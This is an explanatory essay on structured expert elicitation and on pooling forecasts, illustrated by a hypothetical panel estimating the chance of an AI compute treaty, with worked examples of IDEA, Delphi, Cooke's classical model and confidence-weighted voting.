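Other experiments found that people do punish misplaced confidence. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses who got a detail wrong. The mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of that detail than if they had admitted doubt, and the doubtful witness could end up more credible. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers lost credibility when people learned that they had been inaccurate. When this information was missing or cost money, confident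 advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record the more confident the adviser was.

How people express confidence may explain much of the conflict between these results. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who put their confidence into words with people who showed it only in their manner. Both kinds impressed others at first. After their real performance came out, those who had made explicit claims looked worse than cautious people, while those who had only looked confident still came across better, because they had made no explicit claim that could be proved false.

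In AI strategy, both ways of exposing overconfidence are weak. People in meetings convey confidence largely through their manner and phrases such as "this clearly won't happen", and the events in question may be years away. Even explicit numbers take a long time to expose an overconfident speaker. Suppose Ana is right only 70% of the time when she says 90%. A miss is three times as likely if she is overconfident in this way (30%) as if she is well calibrated (10%), but each hit counts slightly in her favour. The evidence favours overconfidence by about 5 to 1 after ten predictions, seven of them right, and by about 22 to 1 after twenty, with fourteen right. If two of her 90% predictions came due each year, the panel would need a decade to be reasonably sure about her, and her confidence would have influenced irreversible decisions long before then.

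### Two speakers with the same belief

Tone can mislead listeners even when everyone is honest and well calibrated. Ngo's point about public statements also applies to meetings, because a speaker giving an independent impression can sound more confident than one giving an overall view.

Suppose Chloe and Dev each conclude from the evidence that a workable inspection method has an 80% chance of existing by 2030. Both know that most of their colleagues say 40%, and both would put the chance at 60% if they had to bet. Chloe says 80% because she is reporting her own analysis, while Dev says 60% because he is reporting what he would bet on. The panel thinks one specialist is bold and the other moderate, and may spend ten minutes arguing about the difference even though Chloe and Dev agree.

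Listeners may then misjudge either of them. Anyone who uses the confidence heuristic will give Chloe more weight, though her evidence is no better than Dev's. She will seem overconfident to listeners who distrust bold claims, even though she would place the same bet as Dev. A listener can sort this out by asking, "Is that your own impression, or where you end up after allowing for what the rest of us think?"

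### Making confidence checkable

Ana and Eli seem to disagree completely about China, because she says "nothing" and he says "something". The chair can ask each of them for the chance that, by 2030, China would accept inspections like those in the trial. If Ana says 10% and Eli says 20%, they are closer than they sounded, and the panel can work out whether the gap would change its forecast. When someone sounds certain, the chair can also ask again for the range they gave on their written sheet.

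Asking what would change a speaker's mind reveals more if the chair also asks about the opposite result. Suppose Ana says she can learn nothing about China from the successful trial. The chair can ask whether a failed trial would have lowered her estimate. If so, the success must raise it. For example, if she thought beforehand that success and failure were equally likely, and a failure would have lowered her estimate from 10% to 6%, then success must raise it to 14%, because the two possible estimates must average to her original one. If she says that a failure would not have changed her estimate either, her position is at least consistent, and the panel can ask what makes China so different.

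Somebody should also write down who said what, because memory may favour whoever spoke most often, as it seems to have done in Anderson and Kilduff's mathematics teams. A record also turns manner into explicit claims, which Tenney's 2019 experiments suggest people will hold against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. The panel might note a few predictions that bear on its question and come due soon:

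| Speaker | Prediction | Own impression | Overall view | Comes due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A named minister will publicly rule out foreign inspectors | 90% | 90% | March 2027 |
| Chloe | States will vote to open formal talks on a convention | 35% | 30% | June 2027 |
| Dev | A second cloud company will offer a test site | 60% | 50% | March 2027 |
| Eli | His old office will publish the trial | 20% | 25% | April 2027 |

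The two columns of numbers stop the panel from comparing one person's raw impression with another's cautious average when the results come in. The panel will learn very little about anybody from one round of four predictions. At first, the record will mainly help by making people choose their words more carefully, because they know someone will read them back in June. The record should go to the whole panel and cover Ana as well as Eli, or it will become another way for senior people to assess junior ones.

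Members can practice much faster on questions unrelated to treaties. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside these ranges about 40% of the time instead of 2%. After the students saw their results, the rate dropped to a little over 20%, still about ten times too high. A chair who hears "I'm 98% sure it will take between two and four years" can reasonably assume that a range deserving that much confidence would be wider.

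Forecasting world events also improves with training. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that volunteers who took a short course in probabilistic reasoning made more accurate forecasts than those who did not. Most of their questions resolved within a year, so the result does not show that the same people would be good at predicting 2030. But it suggests that people who regularly advise on strategy would find an hour of teaching and a few dozen forecasting questions a year worth the time. Some groups also weight members' estimates by their scores on such questions.

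Practice questions also help listeners. After a year, the panel may know that Dev's 60% is usually about right and that Ben's 90% is nearer to 75%, and it can weigh their estimates accordingly. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, cite an earlier experiment in which working together increased the errors of overconfident pairs more than those of well-calibrated or underconfident ones. If Ana and Ben are both overconfident, the panel should therefore examine their reasons more closely when they agree.

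## Choosing a protocol: Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

The panel has devised its own procedure of collecting private estimates, discussing the facts and then collecting private estimates again. Researchers have spent more than half a century designing and testing similar fixed procedures for collecting and combining expert judgements, which they call *structured elicitation*. A chair who adopts an established procedure gets written instructions and some evidence of how well it works. Fixing the procedure in advance also makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the numbers, for example if Ana dislikes the second set of estimates and suggests talking for another half-hour.

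The nominal group technique, the Delphi method, the Sheffield framework and IDEA are four procedures in common use. In all of them, people write down a private judgement before they hear anyone else's, so whoever speaks first has much less influence. The procedures differ in whether members meet, whether they know who said what, and whether they have to agree at the end.

### Nominal groups

Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq devised the nominal group technique around 1970. Participants begin by working alone in the same room, which is why the group is called nominal.

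1. The chair asks one written question, and everybody writes answers in silence for about ten minutes.
2. The chair goes round the table taking one item from each person and writes it on a board. Nobody comments. The rounds continue until every list is empty.
3. The group goes through the board item by item. Members ask what each item means and argue about how much it matters.
4. Each member privately ranks the most important items or writes down an estimate, and the chair adds up the results.

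Researchers who want a number often leave out the round-robin and have people estimate, talk and estimate again. A panel like Ana's should keep the round-robin because it helps bring out facts that only one member knows. Eli can mention his inspection trial without interrupting anyone. When his turn comes, he reads out the next line on his sheet, and it goes up on the board in the same handwriting as Ana's news from the ministers.

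The technique does less to limit the influence of fame, since everyone hears which items are Ana's. The chair could collect the sheets and read the items out without names, but then nobody would know whom to ask about the trial. The private vote lets Ben disagree with his boss without saying so aloud, but it cannot stop Ana's reputation from swaying people during the discussion.

### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* lists its usual features as anonymous experts, a standard questionnaire, a statistical summary of the answers, anonymous feedback, and at least one repetition. A facilitator sends out the questions, and each expert returns an estimate with reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary and asks for new estimates. After two or three rounds, or when the answers stop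 changing, the median of the last round becomes the group's answer.

Delphi keeps answers anonymous, and panelists can't defer to Ana if they don't know which answer is hers. But OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that the experts never meet, so the facilitator has to pass on everything important. If the facilitator shortens Eli's account of the trial to "some inspections have worked", the other panelists miss most of what he wrote. On a panel of five, the content of an answer can also still reveal who wrote it.

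Feeding back only the average can make a group look as if it agrees without making it more accurate. The panel's private estimates were 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%, averaging 18%. If everyone hears that average and moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 11.5%, 14%, 19%, 21.5% and 24%. The spread halves, but the average stays at 18%. As in Becker's networks, the average becomes more accurate only if people nearer the truth move less than the others. If Chloe stayed at 30% because she knew how quickly a two-country treaty can take effect, the average would rise to 19.2%.

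The others have more reason to follow Chloe if they can read why she didn't change her answer. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, conclude from earlier research that feedback should include the experts' reasoning to improve their judgements. They also describe one Delphi study that had long delays, possibly because the experts could not ask one another or the facilitator what the questions meant. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, warned that panelists may still conform to the group even when they are anonymous, though they thought organisations used Delphi too little.

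### The Sheffield framework

Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed a framework for reaching one *probability distribution* that a whole group accepts. A distribution shows how likely each possible value is, so it contains more information than a best guess. The group first reviews the evidence. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median (which the truth is equally likely to fall above or below) and two quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Software fits a curve to each expert's figures. The facilitator shows the curves, asks why they differ, and leads the group to a single curve. Members can keep their own opinions, because the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them all.

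In *Pain score distribution*, a 2026 study of two kinds of elbow replacement, an elbow surgeon trained in the method interviewed the experts one at a time. Each expert had a code for the group stage, so the others would not know which curve was whose.

The framework suits a group that needs one set of figures for a model. Of the four procedures, it leaves the most room for pressure to agree. If Ana says that an impartial observer would surely give weight to what ministers have said, Eli has to argue with her openly or accept her curve. The facilitator needs enough authority to stop her, and should keep the individual curves so that readers can see how far each is from the final one.

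### IDEA

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a form of Delphi with a discussion in the middle. It grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions about biosecurity, which includes keeping out foreign pests and diseases. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and four roles. A problem owner needs the answer, a coordinator runs the timetable, a facilitator leads the discussion and an analyst handles the numbers. One person can fill several roles if there is no conflict of interest.

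1. Investigate. On a briefing call, the facilitator explains the method and goes through the questions. The experts then have about two weeks to answer privately. They may consult anybody except one another.
2. Discuss. The analyst puts all the answers on a chart under code names. The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what would have to happen for the high ones to be right, and then the low ones. The purpose is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the group doesn't try to reach agreement.
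3. Estimate. Everyone answers again, privately.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second set of answers, usually as a plain average, and asks the experts to approve the result. The report also shows each individual answer.

For a quantity, such as how many months it will take to negotiate a convention, each expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest?
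3. What is your best estimate?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the limits first makes people think about extreme outcomes before they become attached to a best guess. People are also less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence than when someone else sets it. The analyst then has to put everyone's range on the same scale, usually 80%. If B is the best estimate, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's confidence and S the common scale, the new limits are:

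lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose Chloe's best estimate is 30 months, her range is 18 to 60, and she is 60% sure the range contains the true value. S/C is 80/60, so her range becomes 30 − 12 × 1.33 to 30 + 30 × 1.33, or 14 to 70 months. This stretching is crude and is mainly meant to let people compare ranges. If the stretched range looks wrong to Chloe, she should change it in the second round.

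The panel needs only the first three questions to estimate how likely it is that a cap will be in force by the end of 2030. The answer is already a probability, and few people can say how sure they are of a probability. Hanea and colleagues accept that the lowest and highest figures have no strict definition for a one-off event, but they ask for these figures mainly because doing so improves people's thinking about the best estimate.

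Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background information until the discussion, so that everyone starts from their own sources instead of anchoring on the same figures. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers running trials on rare diseases, recommends sending a file of evidence before the session. Both can be right, depending on who is on the panel. Fifteen treaty lawyers know where to look and will make more varied mistakes if they aren't all given the same file. Ana's panel has only one treaty lawyer, and Dev would be guessing without some dates.

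IDEA loses some of Delphi's anonymity, since people on a call can hear who argues for what. But the second estimate is private, so a participant can agree with a colleague aloud and still write down a different number. The discussion should do more than a Delphi questionnaire to bring out facts that only some participants know, but only if the facilitator asks for them, because IDEA has no round-robin.

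### How much the procedures add

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a statistical combination of estimates from people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. If the methods were equally accurate and each untied study were a coin toss, Delphi would do at least this well about 0.6% of the time against the statistical groups and 11% of the time against the discussion groups. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. They suspected that the simplified laboratory versions might understate what a well-run Delphi could do.

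A count of wins doesn't show how large they were. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, measured the size of the differences. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. The groups answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given the figure for 1900. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer, so the last price served as the group's estimate.

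| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Compared with a plain average of the members' first estimates | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Modestly better | Most confident in the answers |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | No clear difference | Best on most measures |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | No clear difference | Worst on most measures |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | No first estimates to compare | Second on most measures, but least confident in the answers |

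The differences in accuracy between the four methods could be due to chance. The students answered questions with known answers, had little special knowledge to pool and had no bosses in the room. Graefe and Armstrong expected ordinary meetings to do worse where there was a hierarchy or where members knew different things, but did not test this. The ratings are a warning to chairs, because participants liked meetings much more than the results justified.

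In IDEA's fullest test, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) invited 305 people to predict measurements that monitoring teams would later take on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. Seventy-six people, randomly assigned to eight groups, answered the first round, and 58 stayed for the second. On the 13 questions that the researchers could score, most of the improvement came from averaging. The typical group's error in the first round was about a quarter lower than the typical individual's, and discussion and a second estimate lowered the group error by about another eighth. Six groups improved between rounds and two got slightly worse. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Pooling all 58 people was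 no better than using one group of five to nine.

The reef study also adds to the evidence against choosing people by their standing. Titles, years of experience, self-rated knowledge and peer recommendations did not clearly predict who would be accurate. Peers had not recommended the most accurate people.

Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up mistakes about what a question meant. In one group, all but one member estimated 0.5 starfish or fewer per two-minute survey, but the remaining estimate raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion the average was 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. One participant in the study wrote during the discussion that an answer of 60 had been wrong, and corrected it to 0.6. Taking the median could have removed most of the error without any discussion. But the median does not help when half the group misreads a question, as might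 happen if three panel members took "in force" to mean "signed".

The reef study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try. Hanea and colleagues had the same problem with four years of data from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. There, 150 people used IDEA to predict events such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. Most of those who changed their estimates after the discussion became more accurate. People who commented and shared sources more often also had better scores, though keener members may have been better forecasters to begin with. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), a separate report on the tournament, found that IDEA did well against both an equally weighted pool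 and a prediction market.

More recent tests asked people to predict whether published findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a 2023 study, five groups of five used IDEA to judge 25 claims and classified 84% of them correctly. In December 2024, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reported a harder test, in which groups judged 100 claims from early pandemic research and the researchers repeated 29 of the studies. Experienced people classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. The beginners changed their estimates more after hearing from their peers. The study put beginners and experienced people in separate groups, so it cannot show how beginners respond to someone senior.

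None of these accuracy tests set a famous founder against a newcomer, which is the main gap in the evidence for a panel like Ana's. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether their results hold where members want status or guard information. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review published in June 2026, does describe anonymous Delphi as a way to reduce dominant voices and deference to hierarchy, which it lists among the well-documented risks of panels that meet in person.

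A plain average of private estimates is hard to improve on when everyone understands the question and knows roughly the same things. A second round is more likely to be worth the effort when the first shows that people read the question differently, or that only one person mentioned an important fact.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a structured protocol is the time it takes. Twelve experts who each spend an hour on a private estimate use 12 hours in total. Adding a briefing call, reading, discussion and a second round might bring that to 60, or five hours each. But the organisers of the reef study needed only a conference call, email, electronic forms and standard statistics, and Jiang's team found 15 minutes of discussion generally enough for two quantities. A chair can also decide after the first round whether to continue. The foundation would fund inspection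 research at any chance of a treaty above 10%, so if the average estimate is 18% and even the members' lowest figures average 12%, further discussion is unlikely to change the grant.

Critics also complain of false precision. A figure of 18% looks like a measurement, although nobody has measured anything. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish incomplete knowledge from ignorance, in which people do not know what the possible outcomes are. They argue that neither probabilities nor ranges mean much under ignorance. Defenders of numbers reply that vague words are no more honest. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), who use IDEA to estimate harm from AI, point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction of a tenfold increase can turn out to be wrong, while a prediction of a "significant" increase hardly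 can. Publishing the individual estimates also lets readers see that 18% stands for anything between 5% and 30%. These replies answer the objection for the treaty question, where the panel can say exactly what would count as a yes, but not for a question such as how power will be shared in a world with machines far more capable than people. A range of 1% to 90% for an outcome of that kind would be useless to a funder, and an average of several such ranges would be worse, because it might look informative.

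Written reasons can be shallow. One reef participant's entire comment on a first estimate was "Based on data from link given". Remote discussions may also stop before disagreements are settled, because people have other work. A facilitator can ask each expert for the best reason against their own estimate, and hold a call about the two or three largest disagreements. This is probably worth doing, since people in the 2023 replication study who considered a wider range of reasons made more accurate judgements. This is a correlation, though, and people who think more broadly may simply be better judges.

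The most important objection for strategy is that these procedures need a question to start from, and choosing the question can matter more than answering it. If Ana asks how likely a binding cap is, a careful IDEA exercise will produce an answer about caps. The foundation won't learn from it that rules on reporting large training runs might be easier to win and nearly as useful. Status can therefore affect the result before anyone gives an estimate, by influencing which question is asked. Hemming and colleagues recommend that two subject experts, preferably from outside the group, check the draft questions. These experts check mainly for ambiguity and bias, so they may not notice that a different question would be more useful.

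Open argument is better at this stage because people can reject one another's assumptions. Suggesting that the group should ask about something else is off topic in an IDEA discussion, but it may be the most useful remark of the day in an open one. However, status also has the most influence in open discussion, where the most respected person often ends up defining the problem. Some organisers have tried to combine the two approaches. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a 2025 study of where national security, AI and human enhancement overlap, 33 people each proposed issues, scored everyone's issues privately, discussed them and scored them again, so no single person chose the list. This method only ranks issues, though, and someone still has to turn the top few into questions that a group can answer.

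### A guide to choice

If the panel has one afternoon and a clear question, it should combine a nominal group with IDEA's way of asking for probabilities. Jiang and colleagues fit a whole IDEA exercise into a single workshop, so this is realistic. Five to seven people could follow this timetable:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | The chair reads out the question, and members ask what counts as a yes |
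| 15–35 | Everyone privately writes their lowest, highest and best probability, with reasons |
| 35–65 | Round-robin of facts, without opinions or numbers |
| 65–80 | Break, while a helper charts the estimates without names |
| 80–125 | Discussion of the largest differences |
| 125–135 | Everyone privately writes new estimates |
| 135–150 | The chair shows both sets and records what changed people's minds |

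If the group has only an hour instead of an afternoon, members should send in their private estimates beforehand, and the chair should spend the hour on facts that appear on only one member's sheet.

Six weeks is enough to run IDEA by email and video call, provided the question is already clear. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation alone. The organiser should recruit 10 to 12 people, because about a quarter of the participants in the reef study dropped out after the first round. In the first week, the organiser has outsiders check the wording and holds the briefing call. Participants answer privately over the next two weeks, and the organiser spends the fourth chasing late replies and drawing the charts. The fifth week is for discussion, and the sixth is for second estimates and approval.

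The organiser should switch to Delphi if some members could not safely contradict others even on a call, for example because one of them funds the rest. A funder who sees the individual answers can often guess whose they are, so the organiser should show the funder only the summary and the reasons. Answers are easier to keep anonymous with ten or more members. The feedback must include the reasons as well as the average. The Sheffield framework is worth its extra demands on the facilitator if an analyst needs a single distribution for a model and the members can speak freely to one another.

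When the question is not yet clear, a panel should not ask its members for numbers. Suppose a foundation asks Ana's panel whether AI safety groups should support Singapore's convention. The members could spend an hour openly arguing about what the foundation is trying to decide, with Ana speaking last. They could then silently write answers to the question "What would we need to know?" and share them in a round-robin. The answers might include whether the draft will contain a cap, whether states could check one, and how much a convention without a cap would be worth. The panel can use any of the four procedures to estimate the probability that the draft will contain a cap. Chloe and Dev can investigate methods of checking. The members should openly debate the value of a convention without a cap, and record who thinks what. If they still disagree about what the question is after a second meeting,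 the chair should send the foundation the competing versions, with the best case for each, instead of an average of answers to different questions.

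## Combining the estimates

Once a panel has privately answered a clear question, someone has to combine the answers into a form a funder can use. Ana's panel put the chance of a binding limit at 5% (Ana), 10% (Ben), 30% (Chloe), 20% (Dev) and 25% (Eli). Four common averages of these numbers range from 13% to 20%, and other rules give results as far apart as 0.02% and 58%. The panel should therefore choose its rule for combining estimates in advance, along with the rest of its procedure.

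### Four averages of the same five numbers

| Rule | Panel's result | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18% | The estimates rest on rival assumptions, and only one can be true |
| Median | 20% | Some members may have misread the question or exaggerated |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.5% | Members judged much the same evidence, and very low estimates are believable |
| Mean with half the weight on Ana | 13.1% | Ana's record shows that her errors are about half the size of the others' |

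Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions under which various pooling rules give the right probability. The mean is right when the estimates describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. The panel has already averaged its estimates in this way across a world with a workable inspection method and a world without one.

The median is the middle estimate, so it doesn't depend on how far away the others are. If Chloe had typed 90% by mistake, the mean would have risen to 30% and the median would have stayed at 20%. But on a panel of five, one estimate can also change the median a lot. If she had typed 3%, the median would have fallen to 10%, while the mean would have fallen only to 12.6%.

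To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability to odds by dividing it by one minus itself. Ana's 5% becomes 1/19, and the others' estimates become 1/9, 3/7, 1/4 and 1/3. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184/1.184, or 15.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method, unlike the plain mean, gives serious weight to experts' low probabilities. If Ana had written 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would have fallen from 18% to 17%, but the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 15.5% to 7.7%.

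Under this rule, a single tiny estimate can outweigh four moderate ones. This is useful if Ana gives a tiny estimate because she has seen a signed refusal from Beijing, and harmful if she only wants to sound emphatic. A panel that uses the rule should ask anyone whose estimate is below about 1% to justify it.

Giving Ana half the weight gives a combined estimate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.125 × (10% + 30% + 20% + 25%), or 13.1%. Only a record of smaller errors could justify that weight. Cooke, who has scored hundreds of experts, wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

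### When agreement should raise confidence

Averaging estimates can be too cautious, because an average always lies between the lowest and the highest. Suppose five people each start at 50% on some question, look at entirely separate evidence, and each arrive at 60%. Someone who knew all five pieces of evidence could be about 88% confident, because each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5 and together they multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

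For n people who start from the same probability π and see independent evidence, the rule is

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) × ((1 − π)/π)ⁿ⁻¹

where o₁ to oₙ are their individual odds. The last factor stops the common starting point from counting n times.

On the treaty question, the result depends almost entirely on π, the assumed starting probability. If every panel member started from 10%, the formula gives 58%, because Chloe, Dev and Eli all found reasons to go higher. If they all started from 20%, it gives 5%, because Ana and Ben found strong reasons to go lower. Neither figure is worth reporting, because the members never agreed on a starting point and their evidence overlaps.

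Some forecasters compromise by *extremizing*, which means pushing the average away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that when people share background information, a plain average counts it more than once and stays too close to what that information alone would suggest. Extremizing often corrects this, but sometimes the average needs to move the other way. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where organisers can use past questions to choose how far to push. Ana's panel has none. Raising its pooled odds to the power of 1.5, a moderate choice, would cut its estimate from 15.5% to 7.3%, below the foundation's 10% threshold for funding inspection research. The panel should leave the average alone, since its correlated opinions amount to fewer than five independent ones.

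### Cooke's classical model

None of these rules shows whose estimates deserve more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this, called the *classical model*, which is the best-known form of performance weighting. It has been in use since the late 1980s on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes about ten test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not.
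2. For each question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert whose 95th percentile is 60 months thinks there is a 95% chance that the true value is 60 months or less.
3. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
4. The analyst compares these expected shares with the observed ones, which gives the calibration score.
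5. The analyst also scores how narrow the expert's ranges are, which gives the information score.
6. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

Let s be the observed shares, p the expected shares and N the number of test questions. The mismatch between s and p is

I(s,p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

summed over the four bins, with an empty bin counting as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I(s,p). In other words, it is roughly how often an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance.

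| True values in each bin, out of 10 | 2N·I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The score falls steeply as more answers land outside the 90% ranges. An expert with four answers outside gets about an eighth of the score of an expert with two outside, and an expert with six outside gets almost nothing.

Calibration alone would reward people for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the information score favours narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's information score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the questions, where rₖ is the share of the interval's width that falls in the expert's bin k. On an interval from 0 to 100 months, percentiles of 20, 30 and 50 score 0.86,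 while percentiles of 10, 35 and 70 score 0.25.

Suppose Chloe's true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four ranges and her information averages 0.25, while Dev's fall 2, 3, 3, 2 and his information averages 0.86. Multiplying each person's calibration score by their information gives 0.21 for Chloe and 0.087 for Dev, so Chloe gets 71% of the weight and Dev 29%. The analyst usually chooses the calibration cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. If the cutoff is above 0.10, Dev gets no weight.

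The analyst then combines the experts' whole distributions rather than averaging their percentiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Combining the distributions gives a range from near 0 to near 11, which shows how much they disagree. For a yes-or-no question like the panel's, the analyst can use the weights in an ordinary weighted mean. This assumes that people who are good at judging quantities are also good at judging events.

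### How well performance weights work

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 professional studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They derived performance weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split (45 for a study with ten questions). Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) had found the same in 26 of 33 studies, but the larger set includes those 33, so the two results are not independent.

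Performance-weighted forecasts did better overall than equally weighted ones because their ranges were narrower, and so more informative. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54. Performance weighting therefore suits a planner who needs a narrow range more than one who fears a surprise.

Cooke's team also tested whether experts really differ in how well they judge uncertainty or only in luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, about 2.5 of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score higher than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at judging uncertainty, at least across one set of questions on one subject.

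The method has had critics from the start. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that in early comparisons, Cooke and a colleague scored the combined forecasts on the same questions, and with the same formula, that they had used to set the weights. In the first held-out test, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by Shi-Woei Lin and colleagues had conflicting results.

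Colson and Cooke reply that these tests, which held out one question at a time, were biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a correct 50%. If the analyst holds out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast for heads rises to 68% and does badly on the missing tail. Holding out a head has the reverse effect. The argument is sound, but the newer tests still use Cooke's own score. A study led by Justin Eggstaff offers some independent support, because the middle of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than that of the equally weighted one in 74% of its held-out predictions.

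Small sets of test questions also make the weights unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven experts each got no weight with some choices of 13 of the 16 questions and all the weight with others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

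Calibration scores can also mislead when test questions are linked, so that one surprise affects many answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with strongly linked questions in which the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In a real study of political violence, eight of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and the standard procedure gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Correcting for the links raised the scores, but most of the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

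In Calleo's other simulations, weights with the optimised cutoff did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, because nearly all the weight went to one or two people. Weights without a cutoff reduced the forecasting error by 13% to 19%. A panel that wants performance weights should probably drop the cutoff.

### Voting with confidence

When a group has to choose between two options instead of estimating a number, the chair can weight members' votes by how sure they say they are. In *confidence-weighted voting*, a member who is right with probability c gets a weight of ln(c/(1 − c)), and the option with the larger total wins. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three students judging a suspect. One is 76% sure of innocence and two are 51% sure of guilt. A show of hands gives a guilty verdict,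 but the weights are 1.15 for innocence and 0.04 + 0.04 for guilt, so the weighted vote is for innocence, with 75% confidence.

Meyen's team tested confidence-weighted voting on seven groups of three students. Each student saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. A simple majority of the students' private votes was correct 66.7% of the time. The confidence-weighted vote was correct 76.2% of the time, as were the groups' decisions after discussion. The study was very small. The gap would also be smaller on ordinary questions, because a confident minority ought to have won in half the trials. Like Mahmoodi's pairs, the groups weighted their members more equally than they should have under the formula.

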